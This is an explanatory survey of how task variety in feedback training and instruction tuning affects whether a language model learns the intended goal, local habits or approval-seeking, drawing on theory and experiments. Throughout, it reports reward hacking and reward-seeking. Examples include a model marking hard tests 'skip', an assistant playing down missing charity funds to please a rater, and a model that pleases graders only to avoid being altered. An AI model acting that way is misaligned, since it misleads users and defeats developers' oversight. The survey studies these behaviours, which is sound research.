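# How the range of tasks in feedback training shapes the goal a model learns

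## Feedback training on many tasks, and the goals it could produce

In feedback training, a language model produces an output, a grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader may be a person, a model that predicts what people prefer, a language model with a checklist, or an automatic test. Companies that build general assistants use feedback training on many kinds of tasks, including mathematics, programming, conversation and web search. The task distribution is the full set of these tasks and how often each one appears in training.

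A score measures how good an output was, not how the model came to produce it. A model could score highly on many tasks by learning a separate trick for each, a general tendency to do what users ask, or a general tendency to work out what the grader likes. The difference matters when people use the model for work that its training did not cover. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI say that because people use models this way, alignment, roughly a model's fit with what its developers want, has to generalize beyond the tasks and domains of training. Developers choose how varied the training tasks are, but how that choice affects the model's goal is much less clear.

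### From raw text to scored answers

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. This is in effect one task, and it needs no grader because the text already contains the answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of open models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, pretraining and two shorter stages on selected text and long documents took about 47 days in total, and everything afterwards took about nine.

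The product is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model to imitate good answers to many tasks phrased as instructions. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, used about nine million examples from 17 public datasets, covering chat, science, mathematics, code and the use of software tools. Instruction tuning is not feedback training in the strict sense, because nothing scores the model's own attempts at this stage, but it produces the model that feedback training starts from. Practitioners differ on how much it contributes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook, describes it as teaching the model to put answers in the right format, whereas *Rufus-Air* treats it as the stage that builds broad abilities for later stages to refine.

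In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model on prompts, using the reward model's scores for its answers. Most of the tasks are open-ended requests with no single right answer. Direct preference optimization, a related method that takes less compute, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs.

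When a computer can check an answer, developers can use that check instead of a reward model. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it is usually used for mathematics and programming. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) describes the simplest case, in which the score is 1 if the final answer matches a known solution and 0 otherwise. For code, the check can be a set of tests that the program must pass. The model usually writes a chain of reasoning first, but the score depends only on the final answer.

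Rubrics extend the method to work that no simple test can check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a rubric splits the quality of a response into explicit criteria, a language model judges each one, and a formula combines the judgements into a single number. Even with these criteria, training pushes the model to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, which *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes from meeting the aim that the rubric approximates. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend.

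Developers combine these stages in different orders. Ettinger and colleagues put preference tuning before RLVR. Chang and colleagues follow instruction tuning with six rounds of reinforcement learning on particular skills. They leave RLHF to the end because its judge is the easiest to game and they wanted to train the model against it for the least time. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers who work mainly with checkable rewards often leave out preference tuning. So a model "trained on many tasks" can have been trained on them all mixed together or on one kind after another. In the Amazon recipe, the tasks came in sequence, and each later stage could overwrite what an earlier one had taught because all the stages changed the same parameters.

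### What "breadth" can mean

RLHF and RLVR share one aim, the highest expected score, and differ in what computes the score. If we sort the training prompts by task, we can write that aim as

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_k}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r_k(x,y)\,\big]$$

where *K* is the number of tasks, *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of training that task *k* receives, *D<sub>k</sub>* is the collection of prompts for that task, *π<sub>θ</sub>* is the model with parameters *θ*, which gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with some probability, and *r<sub>k</sub>* is the grader. "Broader training" can mean a change to several of these terms, and people who use the phrase do not always say which.

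In its plainest sense, the range of tasks is the number of tasks, *K*. This is easy to count but can mislead, because a thousand tasks may all be versions of one. *LegoEnv* (2026) describes a system that generates practice environments, each with simulated tools and an automatic check on the result. Its reinforcement learning run used 1,516 of them. Every request in these environments asked the model to change at least one record. After supervised training on such tasks, which never rewarded declining, two of the weaker models lost five to eight points on a separate test of whether a model declines to act when no tool fits the request.

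That points to a second quantity, the distance between tasks, meaning how much their prompts and the skills they require differ. It has no agreed unit, and researchers often infer it from transfer, the change in behaviour on one task caused by training on another. Bhaskar and colleagues found that models trained with RLVR on mathematics did worse than ordinary instruction-tuned models on a benchmark of everyday chat, so mathematics and chat are far apart by this measure. Models they trained on chat prompts instead beat the mathematics-trained ones by 10 to 25 points on chat and creative writing. But that comparison also changed the grader, from an answer key to a reward model, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from distance alone.

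Graders can vary independently of tasks. A company could write ten thousand very different prompts and have one reward model score them all. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives training favours, raises the possibility that developers use only a handful of reward functions. In that case a model might reach the maximum score with one narrow motive per grader, however many tasks there were.

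The last variable is the number of examples per task. A developer with 30,000 scored attempts could give 10,000 to each of three tasks or ten to each of 3,000 tasks. An experimenter who adds tasks while holding the total fixed therefore also reduces the practice on each task, and one who holds practice per task fixed increases the total amount of training. A task's share of the training data also depends on whether it is measured in examples or tokens. In the instruction-tuning data of Chang and colleagues, mathematics and multi-step coding together made up 18.8% of the examples but 49.1% of the tokens the model learned from, because their answers are long.

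### Three goals behind one score

Suppose a company trains an assistant on coding, medical advice and essay writing. Automatic tests score the code, a language model with a rubric scores the medical advice, and a reward model fitted to readers' preferences scores the essays. By the end of training, the assistant does well on all three.

It may have acquired a bundle of local heuristics, habits that earn reward on one kind of task and do not carry over to others. In code, it handles the empty input and returns the format that tests usually expect. In medical advice, it lists warning signs and recommends seeing a doctor. In essays, it states a thesis early and closes firmly. No common aim connects these habits. Training on *LegoEnv* environments produced a pattern that would fit such local learning. The pass rate rose from 37.6% to somewhere between 38.3% and 41.3% within 40 training steps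 and then levelled off, while the reward on the training environments kept climbing. The paper's reading is that the model went on fitting those environments after it had learned the part that transfers. (The gain in pass rate was too small to be statistically significant, and a reward curve cannot reveal a motive.)

The assistant may instead have learned the goal the company intended, which is to do honestly what the user asked. In that case, it handles the empty input because the user needs a program that works, and it lists warning signs because a patient who misses one could be harmed.

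The model may instead be approval-seeking, acting on its beliefs about what the grader will reward. It handles the empty input because it thinks a test probably covers that case, and it lists warning signs because it thinks the rubric probably has a line for them. Recent papers call this reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

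All three assistants could write the same program, the same advice and the same essay. *J* would then be the same for all three, because it depends only on outputs and their scores, so the training algorithm would not select one over another.

Suppose a volunteer treasurer asks the assistant to check a small charity's accounts before the annual meeting and adds that everything should balance, but £400 is missing. The assistant with the intended goal reports the gap. The one with local heuristics has no bookkeeping habits, so it might find the error or fall back on its essay habits and write a polished, confident summary of accounts it has barely checked. The approval-seeking assistant reports the gap if it expects to be graded against an accountant's answer key, but plays it down if it expects a rating from a treasurer who hopes for good news. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection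 model* makes the general point that AI systems can behave almost identically in training yet produce radically different results in use, depending on their motives.

An observer can't always tell from a new task which goal a model has learned, though. All three assistants might report the £400, for example. To tell the intended goal from approval-seeking, the observer needs a situation in which the model believes the grader and the developer want different things.

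The tie in training is also an idealization, because it holds only if graders reward exactly what the developers intended. If one of the coding tests is wrong, an assistant that aims only at correct code will fail it and score lower than one that aims at passing tests. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues from this case that flawed rewards put the intended goal at a disadvantage. The essay adds that the disadvantage need not be decisive, because training rarely pushes behaviour to the maximum score, and many current models probably finish training without ever trying the hacks that would have earned more reward.

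The three outcomes are not the only possibilities. *What goals will AIs have?*, a list of hypotheses about future systems, includes a distorted version of the intended goal and goals, such as knowledge or power, that were only correlated with reward in training. A model with some other long-term aim might please graders only to keep developers from altering it. Højmark and colleagues count that model as reward-seeking too, since under supervision it behaves like one that values approval for its own sake. A model might also rely on habits about what satisfies users in ordinary chat but reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs, not of the model as a whole.

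### What it means to internalize an objective

Most of the research on this question uses words such as "goal" and "motive" without implying that an engineer could find a separate goal component inside the network. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a model has a motivation towards some result X if part of its computation favours the actions that the model believes will lead to X. Describing a model this way is meant to help predict its outputs from its inputs. The definition applies even to very small things, such as a tendency to close every bracket that the model has opened in a program. Under this definition, a local heuristic and a general goal differ mainly in how many situations one short description covers.

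A model has internalized an objective when its choices across many situations, including unfamiliar ones, follow its beliefs about what will serve that objective, and change when those beliefs change. The second condition makes the claim testable. If the approval-seeking assistant came to believe that graders penalize long lists of warning signs, it would shorten its lists, while the assistant with the intended goal would still list whatever the patient needed to know.

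A model can also earn high reward without representing reward at all. *Physics of RL*, an essay that models these dynamics mathematically, gives the limiting case of a model that has memorized a look-up table of good actions for every training environment. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) describes how this can happen. Reward for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever computations led to picking it up, such as recognizing rubbish and moving towards it, and these need not include a concept of reward. Turner also argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake, but the look-up table supports only the weaker claim that they need not.

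Whether a model cheats also does not show whether it seeks a grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter companion to Højmark and colleagues' paper, describes a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip". It hacks the reward out of a narrow habit, without thinking about a grader. An approval-seeking model may behave impeccably as long as it expects good behaviour to score well.

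### The open question

Training on a broader range of tasks could move a model towards the intended goal, towards approval-seeking, or towards neither. Variety may discourage narrow habits, since a habit that works only on essays gets no reward on code. But doing what the user asked and doing what the grader rewards are both general policies, so tasks that defeat narrow habits may still reward both equally. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

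The goal a model learns is harder to predict from the tasks alone because it can also depend on tendencies the model has from pretraining and instruction tuning. Feedback training can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how one behaviour's early lead over others can grow, which the group calls rich-get-richer dynamics. The same tasks could therefore reinforce honest helpfulness in one model and attention to graders in another.

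Direct measurements disagree so far. Højmark and colleagues tested successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from one run of reinforcement learning without safety training, and found that later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. The two models differ in their tasks, graders and much else, and neither study varied the range of tasks while holding the rest of the training fixed.

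## Why many tasks favour one shared rule over many separate ones

An assistant that relies on local heuristics needs a new one for every new kind of task, while an assistant with a general rule can reuse most of what it has already learned. Machine-learning theorists studied this difference long before language models existed, under names such as multi-task learning and learning to learn. Their results give a reason to expect broad training to favour a general rule over separate heuristics. They also show that a large number of tasks is not enough if the tasks are too alike.

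### Paying for the shared part once

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, considers a learner whose related tasks are drawn from an environment, meaning a set of possible tasks with a probability for each. The learner sees some examples of each task drawn, and must then do well on tasks it has not met. In Baxter's handwriting example, telling "A" from all other characters is one task and telling "B" from the others is another. A routine that straightens, rescales and centres the image helps with both. Practice on "A" alone would not show which of the learner's methods work for handwriting in general and which work only for that letter.

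In the version of the model that uses neural networks, the solution to each task has two parts. A shared part turns the raw input into a small set of features, and a task-specific part combines those features into an answer. Baxter proved that, for a fixed accuracy, it is enough to have

$$m = O\!\left(a+\frac{b}{n}\right)$$

examples of each task. Here *n* is the number of tasks, and *a* is the number of examples a learner would need for one task if it already had the right shared part. The term *b* measures the complexity of the whole collection of shared parts that the learner has to choose from. The *O* means "up to a constant factor".

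Multiplying by *n* gives the total number of examples, *an* + *b*, in which *b* appears once however many tasks there are. Suppose *a* is 100 and *b* is 10,000, and ignore the constant. A learner with one task needs 10,100 examples. With ten tasks it needs 1,100 examples of each, and with a thousand tasks it needs 110 of each.

For a network that computes *k* features using *W* adjustable weights shared across *n* tasks, the number of examples needed per task is *O*(*k* + *W*/*n*). Designers who don't know the right features in advance have to use a large network, which makes *W* much bigger than *k*, so extra tasks help a great deal. If the tasks share no adjustable weights, *W* is zero, and learning a thousand tasks takes as many examples per task as learning one.

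For good performance on new tasks, Baxter's theorem also requires a number of training tasks roughly proportional to *b*, which would be impractical for a model with billions of weights. That many tasks would guarantee success, but far fewer may be enough. In an experiment Baxter describes, a measure of similarity trained on 400 Japanese characters helped a system learn 2,600 others.

The guarantee also holds only on average across the tasks in the environment. If the best available error on new tasks averages 2%, it could still be 10% or more on up to a fifth of them.

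### Why near-identical tasks do not help

Baxter assumes that the training tasks are random draws from the same environment as the later ones. Developers of language models choose tasks by what they can write and grade, so the assumption is doubtful for them. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, replaced it with a condition on the training tasks themselves. In their model, the answer to input *x* on task *j* depends on *f<sub>j</sub>*(*h*(*x*)), where *h* is the shared part and *f<sub>j</sub>* belongs to that task alone. The learner estimates *h* from *n* tasks with *m* examples each. It then keeps *h* fixed and fits the task-specific part of a new task from *m*<sub>0</sub> fresh examples. Up to constants and logarithms, its extra error on the new task is at most

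$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal F)+C(\mathcal H)/n}{m}}\;+\;\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal F)}{m_0}}$$

where *C*(𝓕) is the complexity of the task-specific parts and *C*(𝓗) that of the shared part. They play the roles of Baxter's *a* and *b*, so the numerator under the first root is *a* + *b*/*n* again. The new ingredient is *ν*, which measures the diversity of the training tasks. If *ν* is small, the first term is large even when *n* is enormous.

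To define *ν*, take a wrong candidate for the shared part. Refit every training task on top of it and record how much worse the tasks come out on average. Then find the new task that suffers most from the same mistake. The training tasks are diverse if, for every wrong candidate,

$$\text{harm to the worst-hit new task}\;\le\;\frac{\text{average harm to the training tasks}}{\nu}+\varepsilon$$

with *ε* a small allowance. When *ν* is close to 1, any flaw that would spoil a new task also does visible damage in training. When it is close to zero, a serious flaw can cost almost nothing in training.

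Suppose the shared part takes a business letter and produces three numbers, for its length, politeness and accuracy. Each task weights those numbers differently. If ten thousand training tasks all reward politeness and ignore accuracy, the learner can get the accuracy number completely wrong without doing worse on any of them, and ten thousand more such tasks will not correct it. As Tripuraneni and colleagues put it, the learner cannot distinguish a component that no training task uses from a spurious one. In this linear case, diversity requires the tasks' weightings to cover every direction, and *ν* depends on the direction they cover least. The *LegoEnv* tasks had a gap of this kind, because none of them rewarded declining to act.

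The theorem assumes an idealized case in which all tasks draw their inputs from one distribution, the learner finds the best-fitting solution, and the true shared part is among the learner's candidates. The first assumption is false for an assistant that receives both poems and programs.

### Counting bits

Both theorems assume a learner whose design separates a shared part from task-specific parts. A language model has no such division, and it could in principle use its parameters to store thousands of unrelated rules. One reason to expect a shared rule anyway is that neural networks tend towards simpler solutions. A common measure of simplicity is description length, the number of bits needed to write a solution down.

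Suppose, with invented numbers, that a separate rule for each task takes 50 bits. A shared rule takes 5 bits per task for details, plus 400 bits because it must include some way of working out what an unfamiliar request calls for. For *n* tasks, separate rules take 50*n* bits and a shared rule takes 400 + 5*n*.

| Number of tasks | Separate rules (bits) | Shared rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 405 |
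| 8 | 400 | 440 |
| 9 | 450 | 445 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 5,400 |

The shared rule becomes shorter than the separate rules combined at nine tasks. A standard prior halves a solution's probability for each extra bit of length. Under this prior, the separate rules are about a trillion times more probable than the shared rule at eight tasks, but the shared rule is 32 times more probable at nine. Real networks need not follow this formula exactly, but it shows how gradually adding tasks could suddenly change what a model learns.

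The count holds only if every task needs its own rule. If the thousand tasks are versions of one task, a single 50-bit rule may work for all of them, and the 400-bit rule would never be the shorter option.

### The threshold in regression

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this kind of choice in a setting where both solutions have exact formulas. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, sees up to 16 examples, each made of eight numbers and a noisy sum of them using the hidden weights. It must predict each sum from the examples before it. This is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters.

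The researchers fixed a list of training tasks and generated every training sequence from a task on the list, with fresh numbers and noise. The best method for the training tasks is to check the examples against each task on the list and average the tasks, counting better-fitting tasks more heavily. For tasks not on the list, the best method is ridge regression, a standard formula that ignores the list and fits weights to the examples while discouraging large weights.

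With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's errors closely matched those of the list-based method. The transformer did as well as possible on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. On its own, this shift could mean the model had too little practice on each task to learn the list, because the total stayed fixed at 128 million sequences, so each task's share shrank as the list grew.

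To check, Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences while keeping the lists the same. With lists of about a thousand to 16,384 tasks, more practice moved the model away from ridge regression, as expected. The effect reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. With longer lists, more practice brought the model closer to ridge regression on both listed and new tasks, even though the list-based method would have given a lower training error. Too little practice is unlikely to explain this, since each task on a list of 32,768 came up about 3,900 times even in the shorter runs.

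The threshold depended on the network and the tasks. For a smaller transformer, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and adding layers or width to that model raised it. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered the threshold but also made the model somewhat less accurate. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights per task doubled, from eight to 16 to 32, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially, so the model did not need examples from every part of that space.

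This experiment varied the number of tasks and, in separate runs, the amount of practice per task. It kept the task distribution and the error measure fixed. The threshold of 2<sup>14</sup> can't be carried over to language models, partly because it is unclear what counts as one task in a body of text. Instruction tuning, where researchers have at least counted the tasks, is a closer comparison.

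Later work found the same general pattern in other settings. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) gives equations for how in-context learning develops, which match simulated training well. With few tasks, the error on new tasks rises during training while the training error falls, but with many tasks both fall. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) raised the number of tasks from 24 to 192 while keeping the total at 1.2 million prompts, so the practice per task fell from 50,000 prompts to 6,250. The gap in performance between training tasks and new tasks narrowed for both types of learner in the study. The learner with fixed features lost some accuracy on its training tasks, while the one that could adapt its features mainly improved on new tasks. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2025) analysed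 tasks with a common underlying structure and found a sharp transition in the error on new tasks, governed by that structure.

### Does the general solution last?

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, use a version of the bit-counting argument to explain why a network would settle on a method that fits its training data less well than another. They trained transformers on regression, on a classification problem, and on guessing the mix of balls in an urn. For each problem, they estimated the size of the list-based method and of the general method by compressing the code and stored data each needs. The list-based method grows with the number of training tasks because it has to store every one. The general method stores none of them, because it gets the details of the task from the prompt.

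If *n* is the number of tasks, *T* the amount of training and *B* a method's size in bits, their formula for the log-odds of the list-based method over the general one is

$$\eta=\gamma\,T^{\,1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(n)\;-\;\log 2\,\big[B_{\text{list}}(n)^{\beta}-B_{\text{general}}^{\beta}\big]$$

Here Δ*L*(*n*) is how much better the list-based method predicts the training data, on average. The constants *α*, *β* and *γ* describe how quickly the network learns and how strongly it favours simplicity. After the researchers fitted these constants to part of their data, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs very closely. In regression, it accounted for 97% of the variation on average.

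Early in training, the size term dominates, so the model favours the general method. The list-based method fits better, and this advantage accumulates with training and can eventually outweigh the extra bits. In the invented example with 100 tasks, separate rules take 4,100 more bits than the shared one. If their closer fit saves 0.01 bits per training example, they make up the difference after 410,000 examples. With 1,000 tasks, the difference is 44,600 bits, which takes about 4.5 million examples to make up. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, the number of examples needed grows even faster with the number of tasks, because evidence grows less than proportionally with training.

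Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) observed this reversal directly in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Transformers trained on an intermediate number of tasks first behaved like ridge regression and later specialized in those tasks. The researchers, too, attribute the change to a shifting balance between error and complexity.

Studies disagree about what further training does when there are many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that, past the threshold, it only strengthened the general method. In their urn experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly towards memorizing even with many tasks, and wider networks memorized more. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, training on many tasks delays memorization but may not prevent it.

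*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) suggests how both findings could hold. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. They traced the networks' circuits and found two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the lower threshold, the network memorizes the chains before it can form the best general solution. Above it, the general solution forms first, after an amount of training that does not depend on the number of chains. Between the two thresholds, the network later loses the general solution as it memorizes the chains. The general solution lasted longer as the number of chains approached the upper threshold. Above the upper threshold, Gibson and colleagues expect it to last indefinitely, because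 the network cannot reliably store and retrieve so many chains.

On this account, whether the general rule lasts depends on whether the network has room for all the separate tricks. A large language model has room for many tricks, so limited capacity is a weak reason to expect it to learn a general rule. A better reason is that the general rule may form first, and training may stop before the separate tricks replace it.

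### Number and spread are different things

In the regression experiments, the researchers drew tasks from all over the space of possible tasks, so adding tasks also filled in more of that space. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, separated the number of tasks from how much of the space they cover. They represented each regression task as a point on a ten-dimensional sphere and took the training tasks from a cap around one pole. A 15-degree cap contains only very similar tasks, and a 180-degree cap covers the whole sphere.

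Models trained on caps narrower than about 120 degrees did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Above roughly 120 degrees, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, where they had no training tasks. With noisier data, the threshold was about 135 degrees. The number of dimensions and the depth of the network did not affect the threshold.

The team then trained 480 models, using 12 cap sizes and between 4 and 2,048 training tasks. Models trained on too few tasks for their cap failed on new tasks even within it. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks from that cap but not from elsewhere. Models handled tasks from the whole sphere only when the number and spread of training tasks were both large enough.

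A thousand near-identical tasks can produce a shared rule, but it will work only for tasks of that kind. Within that range, it can even do better than a more general rule. Goddard and colleagues found that when the prompt held few examples, narrowly trained models beat ordinary least squares, a general-purpose method, on tasks from the cap they were trained on. An assistant trained on many varieties of customer-service chat could likewise learn a rule that works across customer service but is useless for reviewing a contract.

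Spreading out the training tasks has limits too. Goddard and colleagues cite Hill and colleagues (2025), who found that transformers failed on tasks at right angles to all their training tasks. Such tasks depend on a direction that training never used, which is the case Tripuraneni and colleagues warn about.

### The same pressure in reinforcement learning

These experiments all train a model to predict a known answer. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead trained an agent with reward. The agent moves around a grid, picking up objects and combining or transforming them in the right order to make a target object. It earns +1 for making the target and −1 for a combination that uses up something it needed. The researchers could separately vary the map, the objects and the structure of the recipe,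 meaning which steps depend on which.

Seth and colleagues trained agents on one set of tasks and then switched them to a new set. When the tasks had more variety in maps, objects or recipe structure, success fell less at the switch. The kind of variety mattered as well as the number of tasks, since only variety in recipe structure also clearly improved how well agents did on the original tasks after training on the new ones. The researchers attribute this to the order of steps, which an agent can reuse on a new map or with new objects but not with a new recipe structure.

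Over a longer sequence of ten task sets, more variety also limited how well agents learned later sets. With 16 maps and 16 recipe structures per set, success at the end of each set rose from about 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the last. With 256 of each, it reached only 0.81. Yet those agents' success on the first set rose from 0.77 to 0.93 without further practice on it. The researchers think the agents kept improving at what the sets had in common but stalled on what was specific to each new one. Larger networks and three continual-learning methods did not solve the problem.

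If language models behave similarly, it could be hard for later training stages to add anything more specific to a shared rule learned from broad early training. That would matter for recipes that train one skill after another, like that of Chang and colleagues. But these agents had no pretraining, and the study measured their success rather than their goals.

### Which shared rule?

The theory predicts that a learner trained on enough sufficiently different tasks will learn what they have in common, but it does not predict which shared goal a language model will learn. The regression experiments avoid this problem because they compare the list-based method with only one general method, ridge regression, which is also the correct one. For an assistant, however, the intended goal and approval-seeking are both general rules.

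In Tripuraneni and colleagues' terms, replacing one rule with another that earns the same reward in training does no average harm on the training tasks, but the harm on the worst-hit new task can be large. No value of the diversity parameter *ν* can make up for that, even with a million training tasks on every subject. Baxter's guarantee does not distinguish the two rules either, because it covers only new tasks from the same environment, where both rules would still succeed.

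Description length could decide between the tied rules if one were shorter. The relevant length would be the number of bits needed to add each rule to a particular pretrained model, which may already represent users' wishes, graders or both. None of these studies measures this length.

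## What happened when instruction tuning grew from dozens of tasks to thousands

In the regression experiments, researchers could generate any number of tasks from a formula. For language models they had to collect tasks, and between 2021 and 2022 the largest collections grew from about 60 datasets to nearly 2,000 tasks. Most studies that used these collections tuned a model on some tasks and tested it on held-out tasks, which were kept out of training, often giving it only a written instruction. A model that had learned a separate habit for each training task should improve little on new ones.

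### From 62 datasets to almost 2,000 tasks

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started from a pretrained Google model with 137 billion parameters. They took 62 existing datasets, sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis, and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. To test the model on one cluster, they tuned it only on others. The tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given worked examples.

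Wei and colleagues tested the effect of adding tasks by tuning models on one to seven clusters of tasks, adding the largest first, and scoring them on three held-out clusters (inference between sentences, factual questions and commonsense reasoning). The average held-out score rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven. Each new cluster added both more datasets and a new type of task, so this result doesn't separate the effect of more tasks from the effect of more varied ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers used all seven clusters and raised the number of datasets in each from one to four, where that many existed. Held-out scores rose by almost 10% on average, so extra datasets helped even without new types of task. More training is unlikely to explain this gain, because every model was trained for 30,000 steps, which left less time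 for each dataset as more were added.

Instruction tuning improved scores on held-out tasks for models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters but lowered them for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks had used up the smaller models' capacity.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, found gains in much smaller models. They held out four types of task from training, including inference between sentences and working out what a pronoun refers to. Their 11-billion-parameter model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of 11 held-out datasets at about a sixteenth of its size. Even a 3-billion-parameter version improved with tuning, so 8 billion parameters is not a general minimum for such gains. The researchers suggest that their results may differ from FLAN's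 because T0's base model had first learned to fill in missing words, not just to continue text, and because T0's prompts were more varied.

They also raised the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55. The median score on each of the five held-out datasets rose at both steps. The added datasets were well-known benchmarks, not a random sample, so some of the gain may have come from the choice of datasets rather than their number.

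A year later, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, published 1,616 tasks of 76 types, which 88 contributors had supplied. Their English experiments used up to 757 training tasks and 119 held-out tasks of other types. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. The held-out score grew roughly as

$$S(n)\approx a+b\log_2 n$$

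where *n* is the number of training tasks, *a* is a constant and *b* is the gain from each doubling. A curve of this kind never quite flattens, but each further gain takes twice as many new tasks as the one before. If going from 100 to 200 tasks adds three points, the next three points take another 200 tasks and the three after that take 400.

Training on more tasks could also make up for a smaller model. T5-large scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, while a model about four times its size scored 48.4 after training on 128.

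The survey *Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Google's Flan-PaLM (2022) was tuned on 1,836 tasks from 473 datasets in 146 categories, and that its 540-billion-parameter version beat the untuned model by 9.4% on average. That figure does not show the effect of task count alone, because Flan-PaLM combined more tasks with larger models and examples of step-by-step reasoning, as the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) explains.

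*The Flan Collection* (2023) shows the effect of adding tasks more clearly, using a similar collection. Models of five sizes were each tuned on random subsets ranging from eight tasks to the full set of more than 1,800. Scores on tasks included in training peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and lost less. But on a held-out exam covering many school and professional subjects, scores kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tasks, and every model except the smallest did best with the full set.

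Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, measured both kinds of performance in a larger model. They gathered 1,991 tasks from eight existing collections and used 1,545 for training. They tested the model on new examples of trained tasks, new tasks from trained categories, and tasks from untrained categories. They tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 tasks, with each set containing the smaller ones. Scores rose most on new tasks, from both trained and untrained categories. Every run had 4,000 steps, so each task got a smaller share of the training as the set grew, but scores on trained tasks stayed flat.

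Adding categories had mixed results. As Iyer and colleagues increased the number of task categories from four to 93, scores on new tasks improved when the prompt contained only an instruction, but tended to fall when it also contained five worked examples. The other categories may have added little because the four largest already contained 673 tasks.

These totals are not directly comparable, because researchers count tasks differently. Sanh and colleagues counted 12 tasks in their 62 datasets. An earlier collection, which Wang and colleagues expanded, had 61 tasks from only nine datasets, because writing a question and writing a wrong answer to it counted as separate tasks. The collections also overlap heavily. Some of the growth from dozens to thousands therefore reflects finer counting rather than greater variety.

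### More tasks, more wordings or more examples

A developer with a limited budget could collect new tasks, reword the instructions for existing tasks, or add more examples to existing tasks. Studies that varied these one at a time found that new tasks helped most consistently.

Adding more examples per task helped least. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, held-out performance stopped improving at about 64 examples per task. This is consistent with the theoretical result that a learner with many related tasks needs few examples of each. Iyer and colleagues tested caps on how much weight a large dataset could have in the training mixture. On average, every cap they tested did better than no cap, and a cap of 128 examples did nearly as well as one of 4,096.

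Studies disagree on whether training with more wordings of each task helps. Wei and colleagues compared one, four and ten instruction templates per dataset. The extra templates made almost no difference with one dataset per task cluster, and none with four. Sanh and colleagues found that going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on eight of 11 held-out datasets. It also made scores depend less on the wording of the test prompt for seven of the 11. Adding prompts that changed the task, such as by giving the answer and asking for a plausible question, raised the median on nine.

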